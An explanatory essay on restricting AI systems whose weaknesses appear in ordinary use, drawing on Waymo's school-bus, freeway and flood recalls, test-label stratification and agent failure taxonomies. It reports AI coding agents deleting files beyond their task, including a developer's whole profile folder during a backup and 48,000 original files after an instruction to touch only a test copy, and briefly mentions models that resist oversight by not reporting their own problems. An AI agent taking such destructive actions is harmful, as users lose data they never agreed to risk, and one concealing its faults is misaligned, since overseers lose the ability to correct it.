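# Restricting AI deployment when a known weakness can appear anywhere in ordinary use

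## What is a capability gap that neither a map nor a task list can outline?

A capability gap is a kind of situation that an AI system handles badly although it handles most similar situations well. Some gaps coincide with a place or a named task, so a rule can bar the system from that place or task. Others arise during ordinary use, on any street or in any conversation, and regulators and developers can describe these but cannot easily restrict the system to avoid them. The problem occurs in driverless cars, in chatbots that people consult about their health, and in software agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer.

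In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then moved off too early. Waymo had built them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes classed a waiting car as an obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

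Suppose someone is talking to a general-purpose chatbot about dinner and mentions that one hand has been clumsy since lunch and that their words keep coming out wrong. Those are possible signs of a stroke. A chatbot that would correctly answer a direct question about stroke symptoms might still miss them here and suggest a recipe that needs less chopping.

The agent example comes from Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, an August 2026 news story based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer had asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, for a backup. The agent treated the backup as misplaced, tried to remove it, and deleted the developer's whole profile folder instead. It was apparently working in a Unix-style shell on a Windows machine, where the same folder can be written as two different paths, and it mistook the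 developer's home directory for a temporary copy.

### Gaps bound to a place, a label or a situation

One way to sort capability gaps is by whether anyone could predict, before the system starts work, that the weakness will come up, using some feature that is easy to check.

A place-bound gap can be outlined by location. If a driverless car needs a detailed map and some streets have none, the gap is exactly those unmapped streets. The operator draws a boundary that excludes them and the routing software rejects trips beyond it, so the car never has to recognise anything unusual on the road to avoid them.

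A label-bound gap is a weakness that coincides with a named task. If a transcription service garbles every recording in Welsh, for example, the operator can remove Welsh from the menu. A few customers may choose the wrong language, but the label nearly always matches the weakness.

The school bus, stroke and backup cases are examples of situation-bound gaps, in which the condition that triggers the weakness appears only once the system is already at work. Nobody can tell from an Austin address whether a bus will be stopped on the way there. Agents routinely complete the task "make a backup," so the task alone doesn't show whether the trigger will appear.

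Suppose a ban covers a share *t* of all the triggers and a share *u* of all ordinary use. A good ban has *t* close to 1 and *u* close to 0. For a ban on unmapped streets, *t* is 1 and *u* is only the share of trips that would have needed those streets. If triggers are spread evenly through ordinary use, *t* equals *u* for any ban, so banning 30% of use removes 30% of the triggers, and only a complete shutdown removes them all. Real gaps fall somewhere between these cases. School buses are concentrated on weekday mornings and afternoons, so a ban during those hours can remove a larger share of the triggers than of ordinary use.

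Wrongful deletions by agents seem to cluster much less, though the evidence is a handful of anecdotes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes a law professor who asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and lost a syllabus and a year of other notes, which were later restored from Dropbox's version history. Cross also recounts an unverified report from September 2026 that an agent deleted roughly 48,000 original files after a developer told it to modify only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes that deletion to a type of folder link. A list of forbidden tasks could not cover a backup, a renumbering job and an edit to a test copy under one label unless it forbade agents to touch files at all.

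The trigger can also depend on something a bystander couldn't see. A Waymo car misbehaved around a stopped school bus only if its software also classed the car as being in the way. That combination wasn't tied to a particular road layout, and in the incident that led NHTSA to open its investigation, the car had come out of a side street on the bus's right. The gap was also new. Waymo's cars had long had features for keeping clear of priority vehicles, but the company traced the new behaviour to the August release, so an accurate list of the cars' weaknesses drawn up in July 2025 would not have included it.

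A restriction strict enough to be safe everywhere also rules out some uses that the AI could handle. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that, for AI driving planners with noisy sensor input, a single noise limit for all driving was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios tested. A developer who applied that limit would give up driving that the planner could manage.

### What the existing terms can express

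Engineers of automated driving systems state a system's limits as its operational design domain. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, uses the wording of the 2018 edition to define the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". According to an accompanying note, these conditions can include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

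The term works well for stable conditions. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only in slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and away from construction. The other is a vehicle that stays within a defined area and drives only in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. An operator can check most of these conditions before setting off.

The note about traffic characteristics seems to let a company exclude stopped school buses from the domain, but the car would detect that it had left the domain only on meeting a bus, which is what the restriction was supposed to prevent. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), an international standard for specifying these domains, accepts moving and changing conditions as well as fixed ones, but doesn't cover the requirements for monitoring them. In *Defining the operating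 environment*, practical guidance from the University of York, Hawkins treats the written limits as only the start. A developer must also show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. Hawkins also warns that very detailed descriptions of a domain can become too large to work with, and that no published list of conditions is presented as complete.

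The term "triggering conditions" fits the school bus case better. It is from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard for hazards that occur although nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software misinterprets its images. Triggering conditions are the "specific conditions of a scenario" that can set off such a hazard. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a triggering condition as combining with the operational situation to produce the unintended behaviour. Waymo's fault matches this description closely, since the company reported that the cars' sensors stayed fully functional while the cars drove past the buses.

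A triggering condition can therefore identify the specific circumstances that lead to a failure, whereas an operational design domain can only set boundaries around them. But identifying those circumstances does not show an operator where they will occur or give the car a way to recognise them. Somebody also has to discover them first, and Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, found no mature systematic method for doing so.

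Medical device regulation defines a product's scope by its purpose. Under US regulations, "intended use" refers to the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling", and regulators can infer that intent from what those people claim, how they designed the product and how they distribute it. European law has a similar concept, "intended purpose", based on the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Either concept can specify that a program reads chest X-rays of adults and that a radiologist reviews the result, but not what a user will bring up. The person with the clumsy hand was using a general assistant to plan dinner, which isn't a medical purpose, when the emergency came up.

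General-purpose models may have no stated boundary. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that without a defined operating envelope, such models have too many possible applications for their risks to be tractable to evaluate. Khlaaf proposed borrowing the operational design domain from driving and defining one for AI systems generally. This would give auditors a defined scope to test against and would help with label-bound gaps. It would still have the school bus problem, because a domain that includes casual conversation includes any subject people might bring up.

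Software agents have no equally settled term. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) offers the closest match, a list of three conditions under which an agent should pause before its next action. The agent may lack an input the operation requires, it may be relying on something it has not confirmed, or the step may commit the user to something the user has not approved. These conditions apply to the operation the agent is about to run, whatever the job is called. In the backup case, the agent was about to delete a folder without confirming which folder it was, and the same condition would have applied if the job had been renumbering pages.

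### Three restrictions and a fourth option

Suppose a company and its regulator know that a fleet of driverless cars sometimes passes stopped school buses. Engineers will try to fix the software, but the fix will take time and may not work. Three kinds of restriction are available in the meantime.

A domain-based ban keeps the system out of a whole place, time, task or use because triggers occur there. It relies on a proxy, an easily checked feature such as "freeway" or "therapy" that stands in for the trigger. For the school buses, the proxy was the time of day. Austin's school district, citing 19 incidents, asked Waymo to stop running its cars during the usual pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Enforcing such a ban takes only a clock, so it works even if the cars are very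 bad at recognising buses. But the city also loses every ride in those hours that would never have met a bus, and the ban doesn't protect a bus on a midday field trip.

Trigger detection lets the cars keep running and restricts them only when they detect the trigger. A separate check might look for flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and forbid the car to move until both are gone, whatever the rest of the software recommends. With a good detector, the restriction applies only when it is needed. The detector's sensitivity, the share of real triggers it catches, determines how many buses the cars still pass, while its false alarms determine how often a car sits needlessly behind a tow truck. The Waymo case also shows that recognising the object may be easier than responding to it correctly, because the affected cars had already begun to yield when they went wrong.

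In a handoff, the system passes the decision or the controls to a person, another system, or a fallback state, which is the condition a system enters when it cannot continue, such as a parked car or a paused task. Driverless taxi companies employ remote assistance staff, who advise a car without steering it. For the school bus, the car would stop and ask one of them whether the signals were still active. A handoff usually depends on detection, since the car has to notice that it needs help. It also adds any errors the helper makes. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped and asked this kind of question, received a wrong "No", and drove on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators.

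Most of this fits within ISO 21448, whose chapter on reducing risk includes sections on functional restrictions, handing over authority, and modifying the system itself.

The remaining option, which Waymo took, is to leave the system running without restrictions while engineers prepare the fix. The first event that Waymo later tied to the fault happened on 22 September 2025. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the corrected software reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after that first event. In December, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

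This can be a reasonable choice. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises ISO 21448 as requiring developers to show that the remaining risk meets criteria set beforehand and to keep monitoring the system in the field, so the standard does not require zero risk. If triggers are rare, the harm is small and the fix arrives quickly, a ban could do more harm than good. But the case for waiting depends heavily on the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to check whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The later incidents may have other causes, which the review is meant to establish. Still, more than a year after the first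 event, the regulator could not be sure that the interim period had ended.

### Weaknesses of competence

In all of these cases, a system fails at something its makers and users wanted it to do well. Nobody was trying to make the car pass the bus, for example. ISO's standard similarly covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of a feature. Khlaaf likewise distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings.

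The separation matters because restrictions work differently against an opponent. A person who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can reword the request until the detector no longer flags it, whereas a school bus does not change its appearance to avoid detection. With an opponent, how often a trigger occurred in past use is therefore a poor guide to how often it will occur next. Trigger detection and handoffs also often depend on the system to report its own problems, which a model that resists oversight might not do.

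Weaknesses of competence are common even without either complication. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test of agents in simulated software environments, where users meant no harm but left out details. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. The test's designers chose situations in which a mistake would have serious consequences, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents fail in everyday work.

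## Why can the triggers not all be listed in advance?

Nobody can list every trigger in advance, for three separate reasons: rare situations come in very many kinds, people and models categorize things differently, and the labels on test data don't distinguish some groups of cases in which the system fails. This rules out the most precise restriction on an AI system, which would cover every trigger and leave all other use alone.

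### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard that the term "triggering conditions" comes from, sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Area 1 holds the known safe scenarios, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones and area 4 the unknown safe ones. A hazardous scenario whose trigger is missing from the developers' list belongs to area 3.

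Developers have to shrink areas 2 and 3 by different means. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard's approach to each. Developers evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios directly and modify the system until that risk is acceptable. For unknown scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. They can look for such scenarios by varying the features of a drive, systematically or at random, and seeing what goes wrong.

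*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) follows a single scenario from area 3 to area 1. A program lays out a simulated space with features such as clutter or a narrow passage, and a navigation system runs through it. If the system breaks a safety limit, the engineers have found an area 3 scenario. It moves to area 2 once they record it, and to area 1 once they have a mitigation and can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

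Scenarios can also move into area 3. Waymo's August 2025 software release put some encounters with stopped school buses there, and they stayed until engineers identified the cause. The standard requires field monitoring to catch such changes, and developers must plan it before release.

Reichenbächer and colleagues also stress that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Area 3 might contain a million scenarios that almost never happen, or one that happens every school morning. A developer can therefore comply with the standard while triggers are still missing from the list.

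### Rare situations come in too many kinds

A developer can estimate how much a list of triggers leaves out without knowing what is missing. Suppose a fleet operator has recorded 500 triggers and sorted them into kinds, and 60 of those kinds have come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next trigger is of a new kind at 60 divided by 500, or 12%.

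If we remove one of the 500 records at random, there is a 12% chance that none of the other 499 is of the same kind, because 60 of the records are the only ones of their kind. The next trigger relates to the 500 records in almost the same way as the removed record relates to the other 499, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is also about 12%.

A kind of trigger that makes up a share *p* of all triggers is absent from *n* records with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected chance that the next trigger is of a new kind is therefore the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all kinds. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this chance the missing probability mass. The average value of the Good–Turing estimate is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by less than 0.2 percentage points with 500 records.

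The operator cannot tell from the 12% how many kinds are left. If it were split evenly among 100 unseen kinds, each would turn up about once in 830 triggers, and the operator could hope to finish the list. If it were split evenly among 10,000, each would turn up about once in 83,000 triggers.

The estimate also assumes that the records are independent draws from an unchanging mix of triggers. A software update that adds a trigger, as Waymo's did, changes that mix. If some kinds of trigger regularly go unnoticed, they will be missing from the records.

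The result also depends on how finely the operator divides the kinds. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the method from kinds that a dataset lacks to kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They tried it on 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. With the same recordings spread over more kinds, a larger share of them fell into kinds with few examples.

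Pal and colleagues found that about 95% of the data in another set of sensor recordings, which they divided even more finely, fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. The match is weaker evidence of a general law than it looks, because the researchers chose how finely to divide the sensor data, and with only 275 admissions, not many codes could have five or more.

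Anyone writing a restriction therefore has to trade completeness against precision. An operator could probably list every broad kind of failure, such as "mishandles priority vehicles", but a rule at that level would stop the cars far more often than necessary. A rule against "moves off beside a loading bus because the software classes the car as an obstruction" would be much more precise, but a list at that level of detail would be missing most of its entries.

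Researchers who catalogue traffic have the same difficulty. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) points out that scenarios within an operational design domain can vary without limit, so no dataset can contain them all. Some researchers tag recorded scenarios and estimate how well the recordings cover the space the tags define, but this cannot reveal a scenario that nobody wrote a tag for. Others choose a probability for an unseen category and calculate how many scenarios they would need to record to be almost certain of seeing it. This is the same reasoning as the statistical rule of three, and the result depends on the probability they chose.

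Generating scenarios by computer doesn't remove the limit either. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found no automated method that modelled the real world completely. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality".)

### People and models divide the world differently

Even a very long list of triggers could use the wrong categories. In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that developers gain false confidence when they rely too much on a human description of the operating domain.

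One argument compares machine-learning components with conventional machinery. An engineer can design a mechanical part for a range of temperatures and add a sensor that shows when conditions leave that range. A human operator also understands the surroundings much as the designer did, and can step in when they change. Neither safeguard carries over to a machine-learning component. It works on arrays of numbers, so the conditions that cause it trouble may not be the ones people find difficult, such as fog and rain.

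For example, the image-recognition model YOLOv5 labelled a piece of street art as a bus. In another example, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and lost the information about where the pedestrian was heading.

Ryan and McDermid expect a more detailed description, or more training data, to close a few more gaps at best. They would rather examine the trained model to find the domain where it works, then use the results to design safeguards and better ways to detect when the system leaves that domain. They are unsure how feasible this is, because someone would have to translate the findings into terms a safety engineer could use, and each retraining might change the domain again. The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how often human descriptions miss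 the conditions that matter.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes describing a model's operating domain starting from the data the model will receive, whereas the driving industry usually starts from scenarios. Its main example is a component used during take-off, with a domain that runs up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Nominal data points lie inside these limits and outliers lie outside. Edge cases and corner cases lie at the extremes, and "inliers" are points that a processing error, such as a wrong unit, has placed inside the limits.

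Kaakai and colleagues' remaining category, novelty, comes closest to an unlisted trigger. A novel point lies inside the limits, but would lie outside them if the description had included one more parameter. In the take-off example, the missing parameter is air temperature. A reading of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet looks ordinary, but if the air is warmer than it was when engineers collected the training data, the model gives a response that suits Mach 0.225. They warn that such data "may not be detectable through operational monitoring", because developers who could detect the feature would already have made it a parameter.

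The aviation method defines unlisted triggers but gives developers no way to find them, because people still choose the parameters. In the school bus case, the parameter they would most likely have missed is whether the software itself had classified the car as being in the way.

### Test labels hide failing groups

Ordinary testing can miss the failing cases because testers usually average results over labels that are broader than the failures. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" includes several visually different diseases, and a model can do badly on one of them while its overall score stays high.

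A radiologist first added finer labels to a set of hip X-rays. A fracture-detection model had a sensitivity of 98.1% across all 643 fractures, but only 90.0% on the 38 subtle ones. Those 38 made up 6% of the fractures but about a third of the misses, as calculated from the percentages. If the model had missed all 38, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

A radiologist found a more dangerous case by reviewing the errors of a chest X-ray model. The model often missed pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94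 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected treated patients, who needed the model least.

Both methods require a person to think of the right labels or spot the right pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried k-means clustering, which groups images that produce similar features inside the model. This worked fairly well on the pneumothorax images, where drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error one. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the groups that a radiologist had already identified.

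More recent medical work describes the same obstacles. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information developers hold about each image. Clustering has a further weakness, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If that variation causes the failures, the features that clustering searches may contain little information about it.

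### How much automatic searches find

Some search methods do well when researchers already know which groups the methods should find. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared six methods in *CB-SLICE*, using four image datasets that each had two known failing groups, such as land birds photographed against water. For each known group, they took the closest match each method found and counted how many of the match's ten most typical images belonged to the known group. Depending on the dataset and the model, the average share was 0–25% for Spotlight, 41–86% for Domino and 78–100% for their own method, CB-SLICE.

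CB-SLICE works on a model that first predicts concepts people can read, such as parts of a bird or the background, and then predicts the answer from them. The method finds the concepts that contribute most to wrong answers, clusters the errors by those concepts, and reports which concepts distinguish each cluster. It needs complete and accurate concept labels, including some that can describe the failure. For the bird images, the researchers had supplied the background as a concept, so the method only had to discover that a listed concept mattered. It also found some groups that the researchers had not defined beforehand, including handwritten 3s that the model misread as 2s.

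In real use, there is no known list of failing groups to check a search against. *HiBug2* (2025) points out this lack of ground truth, and also that the field has no standard way to evaluate search methods. People can also misread what a search returns. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study with human participants, found that a description can fit most images in a failing group even though the model succeeds on some images that fit it. A regulator who turned that description into a rule could restrict many cases that the system handles well.

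Anyone who checks dozens of groups will also find some with high error rates by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) built a check called JANUS that shuffles the group labels to see how large a difference chance alone can produce, then retests the surviving groups on separate examples. They tried it on 160 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to answer by looking things up in linked tables. They had made some questions harder by requiring a long chain of lookups. The error rate was 65% on these questions and 7.5% on the rest, and JANUS confirmed the difference. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, another search method found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of them.

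Those benchmarks may still have contained real groups. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach roughly 36 to 47 points, depending on the sample, before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of simulations. Rare triggers supply few examples, so a check strict enough to reject chance differences will also reject many real triggers.

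### What agent failure taxonomies predict

Researchers have also sorted the failures of software agents into categories. These categories would help with a restriction only if someone could use them to identify, before an agent starts, the tasks it is likely to get wrong.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed attempts by three OpenAI models at jobs such as changing flights, managing files and retrieving medical records. They marked the first wrong step in each attempt and identified six failure modes. An agent may fail to find information it needs, misunderstand where it is in its environment, mishandle a tool's output, break a rule of the job, depart from the user's instructions, or run out of turns or text allowance.

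Song and colleagues then changed the agents' surroundings to counter these failures. For example, they made tools report changes of state explicitly and moved ranking and rule-checking into ordinary software. They designed the changes using 30 tasks from each of five benchmarks and tested them on 20 others from each. Success rates rose by 6.7–12.5% on average, so the categories capture problems that recur in new tasks of the same type. But the researchers didn't test whether the categories could identify in advance which new tasks would fail.

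Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, draws on earlier research to list fifteen failure modes of applications built on large language models, grouped under reasoning, input and context, and system operation. Some are too common to serve as warnings. For example, "ambiguous or incomplete prompts" would describe much of what people ask agents to do, including many requests that agents carry out correctly.

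The backup deletion of August 2026 fits Song and colleagues' category of an agent that misunderstands where it is in its environment, but that was clear only in hindsight. Still, the category suggests a check. Before deleting anything, the agent could work out which folder each path actually leads to, and stop if the supposed copy and the original are the same.

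## What does banning a place, a road type or a time of day achieve?

A ban on a place, a type of road or a time of day prevents every failure inside its boundary for as long as it lasts, including failures whose triggers nobody has listed. It doesn't stop the same triggers from causing failures elsewhere or repair the system. Waymo's three rounds of freeway restrictions in 2026 show both the benefit and the limits.

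### Three freeway restrictions in one year

On 11 April 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a freeway ramp closure sign and into a construction zone. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), all six closures were planned and the cars failed to recognise the signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Koopman takes "operational mitigations" to mean measures such as keeping the cars out of construction zones already on the map.

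On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where crews were working, this time by driving between the cones that marked the next lane as closed. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers could find and fix the causes. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that none of the 13 events led to a collision or an injury.

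Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driverless freeway driving. Because the company owns the cars, it carried out the recall by updating their software between 16 and 29 June. The update was meant to recognise freeway construction zones more reliably, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to catch planned closures earlier and to let remote assistance staff do more if a car entered a construction zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, though according to press reports, public rides there resumed on 29 July.

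The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Two episodes drew the attention of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless car permits. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol officers running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the two episodes to 5 and 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week, which fits better with the three incidents of 9 November.

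The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars' freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The spokesperson added that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. To get the order lifted, Waymo must show the department it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, this means proving that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. The department has set no timetable.

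The order applies only within the state, but Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Trips on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. It had no final fix at the end of the month, so the freeway ban is serving as the interim remedy.

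Each restriction kept driverless cars out of freeway construction zones while it was in force, and incursions resumed after Waymo lifted the first two. One likely reason is that the April measures addressed a narrower trigger than the one that caused problems in May. A better list of planned closures helps a car avoid a closed ramp in Phoenix, but it helps less if the car is already on the freeway and the software treats a gap between cones as a way around something else.

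The June software is harder to judge. Waymo recorded 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. A restriction was in force for part of the spring period and the fleet had grown by the autumn, so without the number of freeway miles in each period, the counts can't show whether the cars had become less likely to enter a closed lane. They do show that the weakness was still there when the restriction ended.

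### A restriction that follows the weather

Waymo dealt with floods differently. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Traffic Technology Today reports that another unoccupied Waymo car had already needed pulling out of high water on 4 April.

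Later on 20 April, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. All 3,791 affected vehicles received the restriction that day. Four days later, Waymo decided to make it a formal recall. The restriction was an interim remedy, and in its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

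The car detected the flood but responded wrongly, so a better flood detector would not have kept it out of the water. Waymo's restriction avoided that problem by keeping cars off stretches of road where the weather made flooding likely, which meant they would not have to decide what to do when they reached the water. The restriction also ruled out less driving than a ban on a whole type of road would have, since a road that floods in a storm can stay open on a dry day.

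However, such a ban depends on predicting where and when there will be water. A blocked drain can flood a road that has never flooded before, and a storm can arrive earlier than forecast. According to Koopman, Waymo made quick fixes for floods, school buses and construction zones, and then had more incidents with each. For floods, that would mean cars were still reaching deep water at times or places the company had left open.

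### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any rule that relies on a proxy can be over-inclusive, banning use in which the trigger never appears, or under-inclusive, allowing use in which it does, or both. California's freeway order is over-inclusive because it stops every driverless freeway trip, including the great majority that would never have met a closed lane. It is also under-inclusive if the same cars mishandle closed lanes on city streets. Widening a ban makes it less under-inclusive but more over-inclusive.

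A regulator can judge how well a proxy fits by its concentration, its share of all triggers divided by its share of all use (*t*/*u*). A randomly chosen part of ordinary use would have a concentration of about 1.

Suppose a company bans its cars from freeways at night, which had accounted for 80% of their encounters with closed lanes but only 10% of their driving. (These figures are invented.) The concentration is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8, so a mile of freeway driving at night is eight times as likely to involve a closed lane as the fleet's average mile before the ban, and 36 times as likely as a mile the ban still allows.

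If the banned miles are not driven at all, the fleet will meet 20% as many closed lanes as before. If the cars drive those miles on permitted roads instead, the figure is about 22%, because those roads have some closed lanes too. Either way, the ban prevents most encounters with closed lanes and leaves 90% of the driving unaffected. Austin's schools relied on the same kind of clustering when they asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times.

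Suppose the company extends the ban to daytime as well, so that it covers 95% of closed-lane encounters and 30% of driving. The concentration of the whole ban falls to about 3.2, which is still high. But the extension adds only 15 percentage points of encounters for 20 points of driving, a concentration of 0.75. Daytime freeway miles would therefore be safer in this respect than the fleet's average mile, and the wider ban would look reasonable only because it includes the night. A regulator considering a broad ban should calculate the concentration of each part separately.

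Even a high concentration doesn't make a ban precise. If one mile in 10,000 across the whole fleet involves a closed lane, a concentration of eight means that eight in 10,000 do on freeways at night, and the other 9,992 banned miles would have been free of the problem. Any ban aimed at a rare trigger will include roughly this share of problem-free miles unless its concentration is in the hundreds or thousands. A narrow ban can also have a high concentration and achieve little. Closing one construction site to the cars might cover 1% of triggers and 0.05% of driving, which is a concentration of 20, but leave 99% of the triggers in place.

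The ratio counts every trigger equally, although some are much more dangerous than others. A car travelling at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph, and there may be people on foot in a freeway construction zone. Suppose half of all closed-lane encounters happen on freeways, and the average freeway encounter causes five times as much harm as one on a city street. Freeways would then account for about 83% of the expected harm. A regulator can use that share of harm in place of *t*, and the result may justify a freeway ban even if closed lanes are no more common per mile on freeways than elsewhere.

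### What the freeway ban leaves open

We can't work out the concentration of California's ban from the recall filings because of how Waymo defined the defect. The June filing describes cars that enter *freeway* construction zones and drive at speed in them, so a freeway ban covers 100% of the defect by definition. But if the trigger is really a lane that crews have closed with cones, some triggers are on city streets, where Waymo's cars still carry passengers.

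Whether the cars are likely to fail off the freeway depends on which of the two causes Waymo gave mattered more. Giving too much priority to other freeway hazards is partly a freeway problem. Stopping in a lane of fast traffic is dangerous, so the software might treat a closed lane as the lesser risk. On a street with a 25 mph limit, stopping is usually safe, so the same choice would rarely arise. The other cause, failing to recognise a construction zone, doesn't obviously require a freeway, although a slower car has more time to correct the mistake and would do less damage if it didn't.

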